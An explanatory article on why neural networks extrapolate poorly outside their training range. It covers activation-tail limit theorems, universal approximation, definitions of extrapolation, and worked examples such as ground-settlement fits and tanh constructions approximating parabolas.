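# How neural networks behave outside their training range, and why smooth activations do not make that behaviour sensible

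## What it means to leave the training range

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces a collection of example inputs and outputs. The example inputs nearly always come from a limited region, such as the first years of a record. This region is the training range, and extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside it. A network can match its examples closely and still give badly wrong answers a short way beyond them. This happens with networks whose output is a smooth curve as well as with those whose output has corners.

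A small experiment from civil engineering puts both kinds side by side. The ground under a new building settles for years, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The standard formula is S(t) = S∞(1 − e^(−αt)), where S∞ is the final settlement and α sets the pace. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, set S∞ to 100 mm and α to 0.5 per year, took 20 readings from the first two years, and trained three networks on them. The networks had the same layout, two layers of 32 units each, and differed only in the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input: ReLU, tanh or sigmoid. He then let all three predict up to year 10. A course notebook with the same set-up, *MLP Extrapolation Failure*, supplies further details: random noise of 2 mm on the readings, 3,000 training steps, one random seed. Its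 results, with Kumar's rounded figures for year 10, are these (RMSE is the root-mean-square error, here against the noise-free curve):

| Network | RMSE, years 0–2 | RMSE, years 2–10 | Prediction, year 10 | Prediction, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.99 mm | 104.34 mm | about 290 mm | 573.5 mm |
| tanh | 1.59 mm | 31.95 mm | 60–61 mm | 60.4 mm |
| sigmoid | 1.47 mm | 31.72 mm | 60–61 mm | 60.7 mm |
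| True curve | | | 99.3 mm | 100.0 mm |

The ReLU network continued in a straight line at about 28 mm a year, although the true rate at the end of year 2 was 18 mm a year and falling. The tanh and sigmoid networks flattened out almost at once. Their predictions for year 10 were lower than the 63 mm the true curve had already reached at year 2.

One run per network, with unscaled inputs and outputs (most practitioners scale them), cannot show how large such errors usually are. The smooth networks' smaller error also does not prove that they extrapolate better. The settlement curve levels off, as they do. If it had kept climbing, the ReLU network might well have done better. Over the first two years, the best straight line through the true curve misses it by only 2.3 mm, which is less than the ReLU network's own error there, so errors inside the training range could not have distinguished that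 network from a straight line.

### The network and its training

Kumar's networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. With one input x and one layer of m tanh units, an MLP is the function

f(x) = β + Σⱼ aⱼ tanh(wⱼx + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Each term is one unit. The weight wⱼ sets how sharply the unit responds, bⱼ shifts the response along the x axis so that its midpoint lies at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ, aⱼ scales the unit's contribution, and β is a constant. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

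The activation function stays fixed while the weights change. Five are common enough to matter here:

| Activation | Formula | Far to the right | Far to the left | Smooth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | equals z | equals 0 | no |
| tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | approaches 1 | approaches −1 | yes |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | yes |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), with Φ the normal distribution function | approaches z | approaches 0 | yes |
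| SiLU | z / (1 + e^(−z)) | approaches z | approaches 0 | yes |

A smooth function has derivatives of every order. ReLU is not smooth because it has no derivative at its corner. A function's tail is its behaviour for inputs of very large magnitude. A tanh or sigmoid unit is saturated when its input is so far out on the tail that its output barely changes.

Training reduces a number, the training loss. For predictions of a quantity this is usually the mean squared error over the N training examples,

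L = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

Gradient descent starts with random weights and computes how the loss L would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers L, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. It repeats these two steps thousands of times.

A low training loss may only mean that the network has memorised its examples. Practitioners therefore hold back some data and compute the same average on them, called the validation loss. These data come from the same range as the training data, so the validation loss can reveal memorising but does not test extrapolation. Kumar gives an example where this is easy to miss. An engineer has 200 soil soundings from five sites, shuffles them, trains a classifier on 160 and gets 92% accuracy on the other 40. Every site contributed to both groups, so the 92% measures accuracy on new soundings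 from those five sites, not on soundings from a sixth.

### What the universal approximation theorem covers

In 1989 mathematicians proved that networks of this kind can imitate practically any function, and readers sometimes take the result as a reason to trust them everywhere. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered any continuous function g on the unit cube, where each of the n inputs lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0. He showed that there is a finite sum

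G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(yⱼ·x + θⱼ)

with |G(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the cube. Here σ is any continuous function that tends to 1 on the far right and to 0 on the far left. The sigmoid qualifies, and so does tanh after shifting and rescaling. Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or on the size of the weights.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any compact set, which for ordinary numerical inputs means any closed and bounded region. Hornik (1991) extended the result to every continuous, bounded, non-constant activation function, which includes tanh directly, and showed that networks with sufficiently smooth activations can also match the target's derivatives. ReLU and GELU are unbounded, but Leshno and Schocken (1991), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Functions Can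 Approximate Any Function*, extended the result to them.

The region is the part that matters for extrapolation. In the settlement experiment it is the interval from year 0 to year 2, and a network that meets the tolerance there may take any value at year 3. Hornik and colleagues remarked that the requirement of a compact set is met whenever the possible inputs are bounded. They attributed failures in practice to inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. They did not list inputs from outside the region, because their theorem assumes that every input lies inside it.

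Training may not find a network that extrapolates correctly, even when one exists. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *the extrapolation problem*, argued that if networks can approximate any function, a large enough one can approximate the function that extrapolates correctly. By Cybenko's theorem, some sigmoid network does stay close to the settlement curve from year 0 to year 10. But with readings from only two years, the training loss does not distinguish that network from countless others that fit equally well and diverge afterwards. A blog demonstration, *Failure of neural networks out of training bounds* (2020), trained a network of the kind Cybenko studied, with one layer of 50 sigmoid units, on y = x². The network matched the parabola within the training bounds and diverged from it immediately outside them.

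### Two definitions of extrapolation

The definition of extrapolation used here comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Let g be the true function, f the trained network and 𝒟 the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that could have turned up in the training data. Let 𝒳 be the larger domain on which someone wants predictions, and choose a distribution P over the part of 𝒳 that lies outside 𝒟. With a loss function ℓ, such as the squared difference, the extrapolation error is

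E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], averaged over x drawn from P.

The choice of P is easy to overlook, but it can change the result a great deal. In the settlement experiment, P is uniform over years 2 to 10, and the RMSE in the table is the square root of the extrapolation error. The ReLU prediction is off by about 190 mm at year 10 and more than 470 mm at year 20, while the tanh prediction is off by about 39 mm at year 10 and about 40 mm at year 20. Moving P to later years would therefore greatly increase the ReLU network's error but barely change the tanh network's. This makes an extrapolation error hard to interpret unless its author states P.

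A rival definition is based on the individual training points instead of the distribution behind them. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In one dimension, it is the interval from the smallest point to the largest. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation otherwise.

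The two definitions nearly coincide when there is one input and the record has no gaps. They differ when the record has gaps or there are many inputs. Suppose the readings cover only years 0 to 1 and years 2 to 3. A prediction at 1.5 years is interpolation by the hull definition but extrapolation by the support definition, because no training reading could have come from there. With many inputs, a new example from the same distribution lies inside the support but usually falls outside the hull of any training set of realistic size, almost surely so above 100 dimensions according to Balestriero and colleagues. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compare the two definitions in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* and judge them not completely compatible.

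The support is more useful than the hull for predicting when networks go wrong. Balestriero and colleagues themselves concluded that whether an input lies in the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, since by that test networks that succeed on images would be extrapolating all the time. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, agreed that the hull is the wrong criterion and found that measures of closeness to the training set track accuracy better. Sarle, who maintained an early neural network FAQ, had informally used a similar criterion, reserving "interpolation" for cases "more or less surrounded by nearby training cases".

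### Why the data alone cannot settle the answer

Choy (1993), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, asked an internet newsgroup how anyone could be sure that a network taught y = cos x between −π and π would still output cos x elsewhere. Without an assumption about the target, nobody can be. The settlement record makes it easy to see why. Take the true curve S(t) and add a term that begins only at year 2:

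S_c(t) = S(t) + c · max(0, t − 2)².

For every value of c, this curve matches S(t) exactly up to year 2 and continues from there without a corner. The 20 readings would be the same, and so would any training or validation loss computed from those two years of data. At year 10 the added term equals 64c. The curve then passes through about 291 mm if c = 3, which would make the ReLU network's prediction right, and about 60 mm if c = −0.61, which would make the tanh network's prediction right. Mathematicians call extrapolation without assumptions ill-posed because the information given does not single out one solution.

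An engineer rejects c = 3 because they know from outside the record that soil does not behave like that. Such knowledge helps a great deal. Someone who accepts the formula S∞(1 − e^(−αt)) has only two constants left to estimate, and a standard least-squares calculation shows that 20 readings with 2 mm of noise would give the final settlement with a standard error of about 9 mm. Trained on the same readings, the tanh network's prediction for year 10 was 39 mm too low and the ReLU network's was 190 mm too high. A network's predictions outside the training range always depend on some assumption, whether or not anybody chose it to suit the target.

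Reports of the failure are about as old as the approximation theorems. In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) discussed a case from 1990 and 1991 in which Kramer and Leonard had seen MLPs behave anomalously in a diagnosis task. Barnard and Wessels attributed this to a mismatch between technique and application, not a defect in the MLP, and connected it with the difference between tasks that require interpolation and those that require extrapolation. Xu and colleagues cite their paper and one by Haley and Soloway from the same year as the early demonstrations that MLPs do not extrapolate even simple polynomials.

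Researchers have since given five accounts of what determines a network's behaviour outside the range. The first is that the tails of the activation function determine it, so a ReLU network ends in straight lines and a tanh network levels off, whatever the target function is. The second is that the data do not determine how the function continues outside the range, however smooth the network is. The third is that gradient descent determines the continuation, because it favours a particular one among the networks that fit the data. The fourth concerns networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. It holds that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs tend to move towards the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. The fifth is that a network extrapolates only if its built-in form, including the way its inputs are represented,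 suits the target. *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Browne, 2002) reports simulations in which the representation of the inputs had a marked effect on extrapolation.

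## First view: the shape of the activation decides the far behaviour

An MLP only multiplies and adds, apart from applying its activation function. When the input is very large, most first-layer units receive very large numbers, so they operate on the tails of the activation function. According to the first view, these tails determine what the network does far from its training data, because training changes the weights but not the tails.

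Proofs support this view, and they hold for every setting of the weights, so they apply to every trained network regardless of the data or training method.

### The limit theorems

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved two theorems about networks of any fixed width and depth. Choose a direction u, a vector of length one, and let the input move outwards along it as x = zu, with z growing. For a ReLU network there are a matrix W_u and a vector b_u, which depend only on the direction once the weights are fixed, such that

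‖f(zu) − (zW_u u + b_u)‖ → 0 as z → ∞.

For a tanh network there is a constant vector v_u such that

‖f(zu) − v_u‖ → 0 as z → ∞.

Far outside the training range, the ReLU network's output follows a straight line and the tanh network's output levels off to a plateau. A single input can move in only two directions, so each network has one line or plateau on the far right and another on the far left.

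In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unit j receives z(wⱼ·u) + bⱼ. If wⱼ·u is positive, this input eventually rises above zero and stays there as z grows, and the unit passes it on unchanged. If wⱼ·u is negative, the unit's output eventually reaches zero and stays there. If wⱼ·u is zero, the output is constant along the ray. Once the last unit has switched on or off, the network's output is a sum of straight lines and constants, so it is exactly straight. A second hidden layer then receives inputs that change linearly with z, so the same argument applies to it.

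The tanh proof goes through the layers in order. In the first layer, unit j again receives z(wⱼ·u) + bⱼ. If wⱼ·u is positive, this input tends to +∞ and the unit's output tends to 1. If wⱼ·u is negative, the output tends to −1. If it is zero, the output stays at tanh(bⱼ). We write s⁽¹⁾ for the vector of these limits.

The second layer applies tanh to weighted sums of the first layer's outputs. Those outputs approach s⁽¹⁾ and tanh is continuous, so the second layer's outputs approach

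s⁽²⁾ = tanh(W⁽²⁾s⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾).

Each later layer also approaches fixed values, given by s⁽ℓ⁾ = tanh(W⁽ℓ⁾s⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ℓ⁾). The output of a network with L hidden layers is a weighted sum of the last layer plus a constant, so it approaches v_u = α·s⁽ᴸ⁾ + β. Only the first layer has to saturate for the output to approach this limit. Units in later layers receive inputs that approach finite values, so their outputs can settle anywhere between −1 and 1.

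These limits rule out a large class of targets, whatever the weights. Suppose the true function is sin x. Far enough out, a tanh network's output is practically a constant v, and the mean squared difference between v and sin x over one full period is 1/2 + v². That is never less than 1/2, the error of a network that always outputs zero. A ReLU network whose final line has any slope does worse, and its error keeps growing with distance. On x², the error of both kinds of network grows without bound.

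### How fast a tanh network approaches its plateau

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, added a rate for networks with one input and one output. They start from a bound on the tail,

|tanh z − sgn(z)| ≤ 2e^(−2|z|),

where sgn(z) is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z. The bound follows from 1 − tanh z = 2/(e^(2z) + 1). Take a first-layer unit with a nonzero weight wⱼ, and let x be positive. The unit receives a number of size at least |wⱼ|x − |bⱼ|, so its output differs from its limit by at most

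2e^(2|bⱼ|) · e^(−2|wⱼ|x).

The unit with the smallest nonzero weight is the slowest to settle. For the whole first layer this gives

‖h⁽¹⁾(x) − s⁽¹⁾‖ ≤ C₁e^(−κx), with κ = 2 min|wⱼ|,

where h⁽¹⁾(x) is the vector of first-layer outputs. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so each later layer can enlarge the remaining difference by no more than the norm of its weight matrix. At the output,

|f(x) − f∞| ≤ ‖α‖ · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽²⁾‖ · C₁ · e^(−κx).

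The first layer sets the exponent in this bound, and the later layers change only the constant in front. For sigmoid networks, the tail bound is e^(−|z|) and the steepest slope is 1/4, so the same steps give exponential convergence with half the exponent.

The paper gives two versions of this result, which are not equivalent. According to an informal proposition in the main text, the network converges exponentially to a constant "as it approaches the border of the training domain". The appendix proves convergence only as x goes to plus or minus infinity. The proof does not use the training data, and the right-hand border b appears in the formal inequality only because e^(−κx) is rewritten as e^(−κb) · e^(−κ(x−b)), with the factor e^(−κb) absorbed into the constant.

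A network with a single tanh unit can still be far from its plateau at the edge of its training range. For example, f(x) = 10 tanh(0.1x) levels off at 10 as x grows, but at the right-hand edge of a training range from −1 to 1, its output is only 0.997 and still rising with a slope of 0.99.

### GELU and SiLU networks

Most current language models use smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU and SiLU. Ziyin and colleagues observed that their proofs depend only on how the activation behaves at large positive and negative inputs, so the ReLU theorem extends to continuous activations that approach ReLU there. They give SiLU (also called Swish) as an example, and GELU meets the same condition. Smoothness rounds off the corners, so the network approaches its final straight line gradually, whereas a ReLU network reaches it exactly.

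A GELU network need not behave like a single GELU unit, which grows on the right and flattens on the left when its weight is positive. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network would do the same. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 GELU units on y = x² between −3 and 3, and it diverged on both sides.

Two units are enough to see why. Give one the weight +1 and the other the weight −1, and add their outputs. Since Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x), the sum is

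xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1) = x · erf(x/√2).

The error function erf tends to 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum behaves like |x| far from zero in both directions. Each unit grows on the side where the other is flat. For SiLU, the corresponding sum is x · tanh(x/2), which also behaves like |x| far from zero.

In a network with many units, the units with positive weights determine the slope on the far right, and those with negative weights determine the slope on the far left. Rocha and colleagues counted 34 positive and 30 negative weights in their trained network. The contributions aⱼwⱼ summed to +5.50 over the positive weights and −5.93 over the negative ones, which matched the slopes they measured directly. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

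They repeated the fit at widths from 4 to 128 with three random seeds each. Fourteen of the 15 networks had weights of both signs and diverged on both sides. The other network fit poorly, and all its weights ended up positive, so its output returned to the constant β on the left. Such cases should be rare in wide networks. If the starting weights are equally likely to have either sign, the chance that they all have the same sign is 2^(1−m) for m units, which is one in eight for four units and negligible for 64.

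For a network with one input and one hidden layer, f(x) = β + Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼx + bⱼ) with no weight wⱼ equal to zero, the limits can be written down directly:

| Activation σ | Tails of σ (left, right) | Network on the far right | Network on the far left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, SiLU | 0 and z | line with slope Σ aⱼwⱼ over units with wⱼ > 0 | line with slope Σ aⱼwⱼ over units with wⱼ < 0 |
| tanh | −1 and 1 | constant β + Σ aⱼ sgn(wⱼ) | constant β − Σ aⱼ sgn(wⱼ) |
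| sigmoid | 0 and 1 | constant β + Σ aⱼ over units with wⱼ > 0 | constant β + Σ aⱼ over units with wⱼ < 0 |

Unbounded tails can give a smaller error than bounded ones over a limited distance. When Rocha and colleagues compared ReLU, sigmoid and GELU networks between −6 and 6, the GELU network stayed closest to the parabola. Two straight lines rising away from the centre approximate a parabola fairly well over a short distance.

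### Experiments just outside the range

A limit at infinity is compatible with any behaviour over a finite distance, so the proofs alone cannot show that networks approach their limits soon after leaving the training range. Ziyin and colleagues tested this by training networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on four functions, y = x, y = tanh x, y = sin x and y = x². The training inputs ran from −5 to 5, leaving out the stretch between −1 and 1. Over 21 independent runs, the ReLU networks' predictions diverged towards plus or minus infinity and the tanh networks' predictions levelled off towards a constant, consistent with the theorems. Neither kind reproduced the sine wave's periodic pattern, even in the gap between −1 and 1. Their plots show the median prediction with a 90% band but no error figures, so the results establish the type of behaviour better than its size.

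Hsieh (2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of the activation in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*. He drew 100 inputs from a normal distribution, computed y = x + 0.2x² and added noise with twice the standard deviation of the signal. He then fitted networks with each of three activations: the sigmoid, the Gaussian e^(−z²) and softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth function with the same tails as ReLU. He left the hidden weights at their random starting values and fitted only the output weights, using least squares.

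For each activation, Hsieh averaged 100 such networks. The three averages nearly coincided inside the training range and separated outside it. The sigmoid average stayed bounded, the Gaussian one returned to zero, and the softplus one ended in a straight line. Hsieh did not use gradient descent, so a bias of gradient descent cannot explain the difference. Individual networks with the same activation shared a type of tail but gave very different values outside the range, which shows a limit of this view.

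Hsieh recommended against using any of these continuations for inputs far outside the training range. In tests on six environmental datasets, his networks generally beat linear regression on inputs resembling the training data but often lost to it on outlying ones, where replacing the network's continuation with a linear one tended to help. This result depends on the targets as much as the networks, since a straight line happened to fit many of those records better than the networks' continuations did.

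If the tails decide, a tanh network should succeed when the target itself has tanh tails. Xu and colleagues tested this with MLPs of two or four layers and widths of 64, 128 and 512. The target was the sum of tanh(xᵢ) over one or eight inputs, with each input between −100 and 100 in training and between −200 and 200 in the test. The tanh networks extrapolated well. They did not do so on quadratic, cosine or linear targets. (For the quadratic targets the ranges were narrower, −1 to 1 in training and −5 to 5 in the test.)

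Even on the matching target, success required a sufficiently wide training range, probably because the training data must include the plateau that the network has to continue. Tanh is within half a percent of its limit once |x| exceeds 3, so the target is nearly flat across 97% of the interval from −100 to 100. Data from −1 to 1 would contain no plateau. The test was also fairly mild for networks with one input. The training range covers half of the test interval from −200 to 200, so about half of the test inputs required no extrapolation. With eight inputs, that share falls to one in 256.

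Xu and colleagues also found that networks with cosine or quadratic activations can extrapolate when the target function resembles the activation. The cosine results are more selective because those networks were hard to train. The researchers tested them with only one or two inputs and reported only those that had fitted their training data reasonably well.

### A case where tanh did much better

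Physicists who study quarkonium have a problem that seems to suit the tanh tail. Quarkonium is a particle made of a heavy quark and its own antiquark, and it exists in a series of excited states with increasing masses. Only a few of these masses are known. Zhang, Chen and Martin Contreras (2026), in *Heavy Quarkonium Spectrum and Decay Constants from a Neural-Network-Based Holographic Model*, used an MLP with five hidden layers of 128 units to represent the slope Φ′(z) of an unknown function in a theoretical model. The slope determines a potential,

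U(z) = 3/(4z²) + Φ′(z)/(2z) + Φ′(z)²/4 − Φ″(z)/2,

and an equation of the Schrödinger type turns this potential into a list of masses.

In one study, researchers trained networks on the masses of the lowest three states of charmonium, which contains charm quarks, and the lowest four of bottomonium, which contains bottom quarks. They then used the networks to predict the masses of the fourth charmonium state and the fifth and sixth bottomonium states. They compared three activations, with the same number of units, training time and initialisation method for each. They report that the tanh network came within 0.5% of the measured masses. For the higher states, the ReLU network's predictions were more than 5% too high, and the SiLU network's were more than 8% too high.

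According to Zhang and colleagues, the result arises because a tanh network can produce a steep tail only by enlarging its output weights, which also shifts the curve at the training points and raises the training loss. A ReLU network can put a corner just beyond the last few points and turn upwards there with little increase in training loss. Zhang and colleagues list SiLU with tanh as bounded in one sentence, but SiLU grows like ReLU for large positive inputs, as they note a little later.

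Another possible reason comes from the formula for U. If Φ′ grows along a straight line, as it does far out for a ReLU or SiLU network, U grows like z² and the squared masses rise in equal steps, but the measured squared masses rise more slowly. If Φ′ instead bends towards a plateau, U grows more slowly and the higher states are closer together. The tanh network may therefore have done well for the same reason as in the settlement experiment, because its tail happened to suit the target.

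The evidence is thin because the paper shows only one fit per activation, based on three or four states, so readers can't tell how much the errors would vary between runs. The 0.5% figure also conflicts with the paper's table of bottomonium masses. In that table, the tanh network predicts 11,150 MeV for the sixth state, but the measured mass is 11,000 MeV, an error of about 1.4%. The errors for the other two predicted masses are 0.03% and 0.2%.

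### How far away, and at what height

For someone who wants a prediction, the theorems leave out two numbers: the distance at which the limit takes hold, and the value of the limit. The distance depends on the weights. Since tanh 3 = 0.995, a tanh unit with weight w and no bias is close to saturation at

|x| = 3/|w|.

A bias b moves the unit's centre to −b/w, and the distance to saturation is measured from there. If the training range is −1 to 1, a unit with no bias and a weight of 3 saturates at the edge of the range. With a weight of 1 it saturates at 3, and with a weight of 0.1 it saturates at 30.

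Small weights are common. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, by default draws the starting weights of a layer with one input uniformly between −1 and 1. About half of those weights are smaller than 0.5 in size, and their units saturate only at distances of more than 6 from their centres. Training may enlarge the weights, but larger weights do little to improve the fit when the target is nearly straight within the training range. ReLU networks have a similar gap between the theorem and practice, because a unit's corner lies at −b/w, which may be far outside the training range, and the network can still bend there.

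With several inputs, the distance also depends on the direction. Along a direction u, unit j saturates at about z = 3/|wⱼ·u| if its bias is zero. This distance grows without limit as u approaches a right angle to wⱼ, however large the weights are. The theorem holds for each direction separately, but there may be no single distance beyond which the network has levelled off in every direction.

The number of plateaus grows as well. With two input variables, each first-layer unit switches between 1 and −1 across a line through the origin. A first layer of m units can divide the plane into up to 2m sectors, each with its own plateau, so the network can give quite different outputs at two points equally far from the data.

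The height of a plateau need not match the target's value at the edge of the training range, because the formulas in the table contain no term for that value. Rocha and colleagues saw this with their sigmoid network on y = x². The target equals 9 at the edges, x = ±3, but the network's output kept rising beyond them and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A plateau can also lie outside the range of the training outputs. Ziyin and colleagues fitted a tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 units to 25 readings of one person's body temperature, taken over ten days and all between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. Twenty days beyond the data, the network predicted more than 39 °C, as did a ReLU network.

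A network of bounded units can still make extreme predictions. For one dataset, Hsieh trained ensembles of networks to predict fine-particle pollution in Beijing from weather records. Accumulated rainfall never exceeded 51.1 mm in the training data, but it reached 223 mm during a storm in July 2012, when observed pollution fell to a low level. Of the 100 sigmoid networks in one ensemble, most predicted large, physically impossible negative concentrations, and many others predicted large positive ones. Such predictions are possible because the output weights that multiply the sigmoid units are unbounded, even though each unit stays between 0 and 1.

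The one-unit network from earlier shows that we may learn little about the plateau from data in the training range. Between −1 and 1, the function 10 tanh(0.1x) differs from the straight line y = x by at most 0.003, and 5 tanh(0.2x) differs from it by at most 0.013. With even modest noise in the data, nobody could tell the two functions apart within that range. At x = 10, however, they give 7.6 and 4.8, and their plateaus are at 10 and 5. In general, as w gets smaller, (1/w) tanh(wx) fits the line better inside the range, and its plateau becomes higher and more distant.

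## Second view: data from a bounded range cannot fix the rest, however smooth the network

Requiring smoothness would exclude the alternative settlement curves S(t) + c · max(0, t − 2)², because their second derivative jumps at year 2, but it would still allow other curves that match S(t) up to year 2 and differ afterwards. One such curve adds to S(t) a term that is 0 up to year 2 and k · e^(−1/(t−2)) afterwards. This term and all its derivatives shrink to zero at year 2, so the new curve has derivatives of every order. At year 10 the term equals 0.88k, and the curve passes close to the ReLU network's prediction if k = 217 and close to the tanh network's if k = −45.

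According to the second view, the main fact about extrapolation is that data from a bounded range do not determine how a network behaves outside that range. The limit theorem for tanh networks does little to change this, since it does not specify the plateau's height or how far from the data the plateau begins.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

In ordinary speech a smooth curve is a gentle one, but a function can have derivatives of every order and they may still be enormous. A function varies slowly if it has a small Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L such that

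|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y.

For a differentiable function of one variable, L is the steepest slope. A function is bounded if its size never exceeds some fixed number, and it is correct at an input if it comes close to the target there. A smooth function can lack any of these properties:

| Property | A smooth function that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Slowly varying | tanh(1000x), whose slope at zero is 1,000 |
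| Bounded | 2x, or a GELU network that ends in a sloping line |
| Correct | the tanh settlement network, 39 mm too low at year 10 |

Every tanh MLP is smooth and bounded and has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound and the constant depend on the weights and can be arbitrarily large if the weights are not restricted.

Rocha and colleagues point out that even a small error outside the training range can be luck, because a saturating network's plateau may happen to lie near a target that also levels off.

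### A step outside the range that leaves no trace inside it

Take any tanh network that fits its data on the interval from −1 to 1, and add one more unit by hand:

u(x) = 10(1 + tanh(5(x − 3))).

This is an ordinary unit with input weight 5, bias −15 and output weight 10, together with an increase of 10 in the network's constant β. Since u rises from left to right, its largest value in the training range is at x = 1:

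u(1) = 10(1 + tanh(−10)) = 20/(1 + e²⁰) ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁸.

The old and new networks agree to about seven decimal places wherever there are data. Beyond that range, they differ by 0.0009 at x = 2, by 10 at x = 3 and by about 20 from x = 4 onwards.

On a computer the agreement is even closer. Programs commonly train networks with 32-bit numbers, whose spacing just inside ±1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Since tanh(−10) is only 4 × 10⁻⁹ above −1, it rounds to −1. The new unit's output is then exactly −1 on every training input, and its contribution, 10 + 10 · (−1), is exactly zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's input weight and bias contains the factor 1 − tanh², which also rounds to zero, so plain gradient descent would never move the step. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, would eventually shrink the step.

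The position and height of the step are arbitrary. A step at x = 1.5 needs an input weight of 20 to have as little effect on the training range, and a row of small steps can approximate almost any curve. The same is true of GELU networks. Adding the unit 4 · GELU(5(x − 3)) changes the output by at most 3 × 10⁻²² for x between −1 and 1, but by 140 at x = 10, and the change keeps growing as x increases.

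Measuring the slope at the data would not reveal the step either. The tanh unit has a slope of 50 at x = 3 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ at x = 1. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes two standard estimates of a network's Lipschitz constant. The lower estimate comes from slopes measured at the data. The upper estimate is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The added unit leaves the lower estimate practically unchanged but raises the upper estimate to at least 5 × 10 = 50.

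### A close fit to a parabola that levels off

One could object that the added unit does nothing useful inside the range, so a good training method would never produce it. In the next example every unit contributes to the fit. Choose b > 0 so that tanh²(b) = 1/3, which gives b ≈ 0.658, and choose a small number h. Define

f(x) = [tanh(b + hx) + tanh(b − hx) − 2 tanh(b)] / (h² tanh″(b)).

This is a tanh network with two units whose input weights are h and −h. It approximates x². To see why, expand both units in powers of hx. The odd powers cancel, which leaves

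tanh(b + hx) + tanh(b − hx) = 2 tanh(b) + tanh″(b) h²x² + tanh⁗(b) h⁴x⁴/12 + …

Subtracting 2 tanh(b) and dividing by h² tanh″(b) gives

f(x) = x² + [tanh⁗(b)/tanh″(b)] · h²x⁴/12 + …

Write t for tanh(b). Differentiating tanh repeatedly gives tanh″(b) = −2t(1 − t²) and tanh⁗(b) = 8t(2 − 3t²)(1 − t²), so their ratio is −4(2 − 3t²). With t² = 1/3 the ratio is −4, and

f(x) ≈ x² − h²x⁴/3.

Between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.003 for h = 0.1 and 0.0008 for h = 0.05.

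For the plateau, let x grow. The first unit tends to 1 and the second to −1, so they cancel and only −2t remains in the numerator. With t² = 1/3 the denominator is −4th²/3, and the plateau is

−2t / (−4th²/3) = 1.5/h².

The plateau is at 150 for h = 0.1 and at 600 for h = 0.05. For the values in between, the addition formula for tanh gives an exact expression, f(x) = 3T²/(h²(3 − T²)) with T = tanh(hx):

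| x | x² | Network with h = 0.1 | Network with h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| 10 | 100 | 71.9 | 92.0 |
| 20 | 400 | 134.6 | 287.6 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 150.0 | 599.8 |

The two networks differ by at most 0.0025 inside the training range and by 450 far outside it. Reducing h improves the fit and moves the failure further out, just as reducing the weight does for the single tanh unit that approximated y = x.

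Mathematicians use this device to prove that small networks can be accurate. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, built a network that multiplies two numbers u and v with four smooth units. For an activation σ whose second derivative at zero is not zero (a bias can arrange this), they took

[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / (4σ″(0)),

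which equals uv up to a relative error of order u² + v². Scaling the inputs down and the output up makes the error as small as one likes. They judged a scale factor of about 10, which corresponds to h = 0.1, to be good enough in practice.

*On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra, 2021) extends the idea to higher powers. Its networks approximate an odd power xᵖ on a fixed interval from −M to M with an error of order h², and their output weights grow like h⁻ᵖ. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) uses a similar construction to multiply many numbers, again with inputs confined to a fixed interval.

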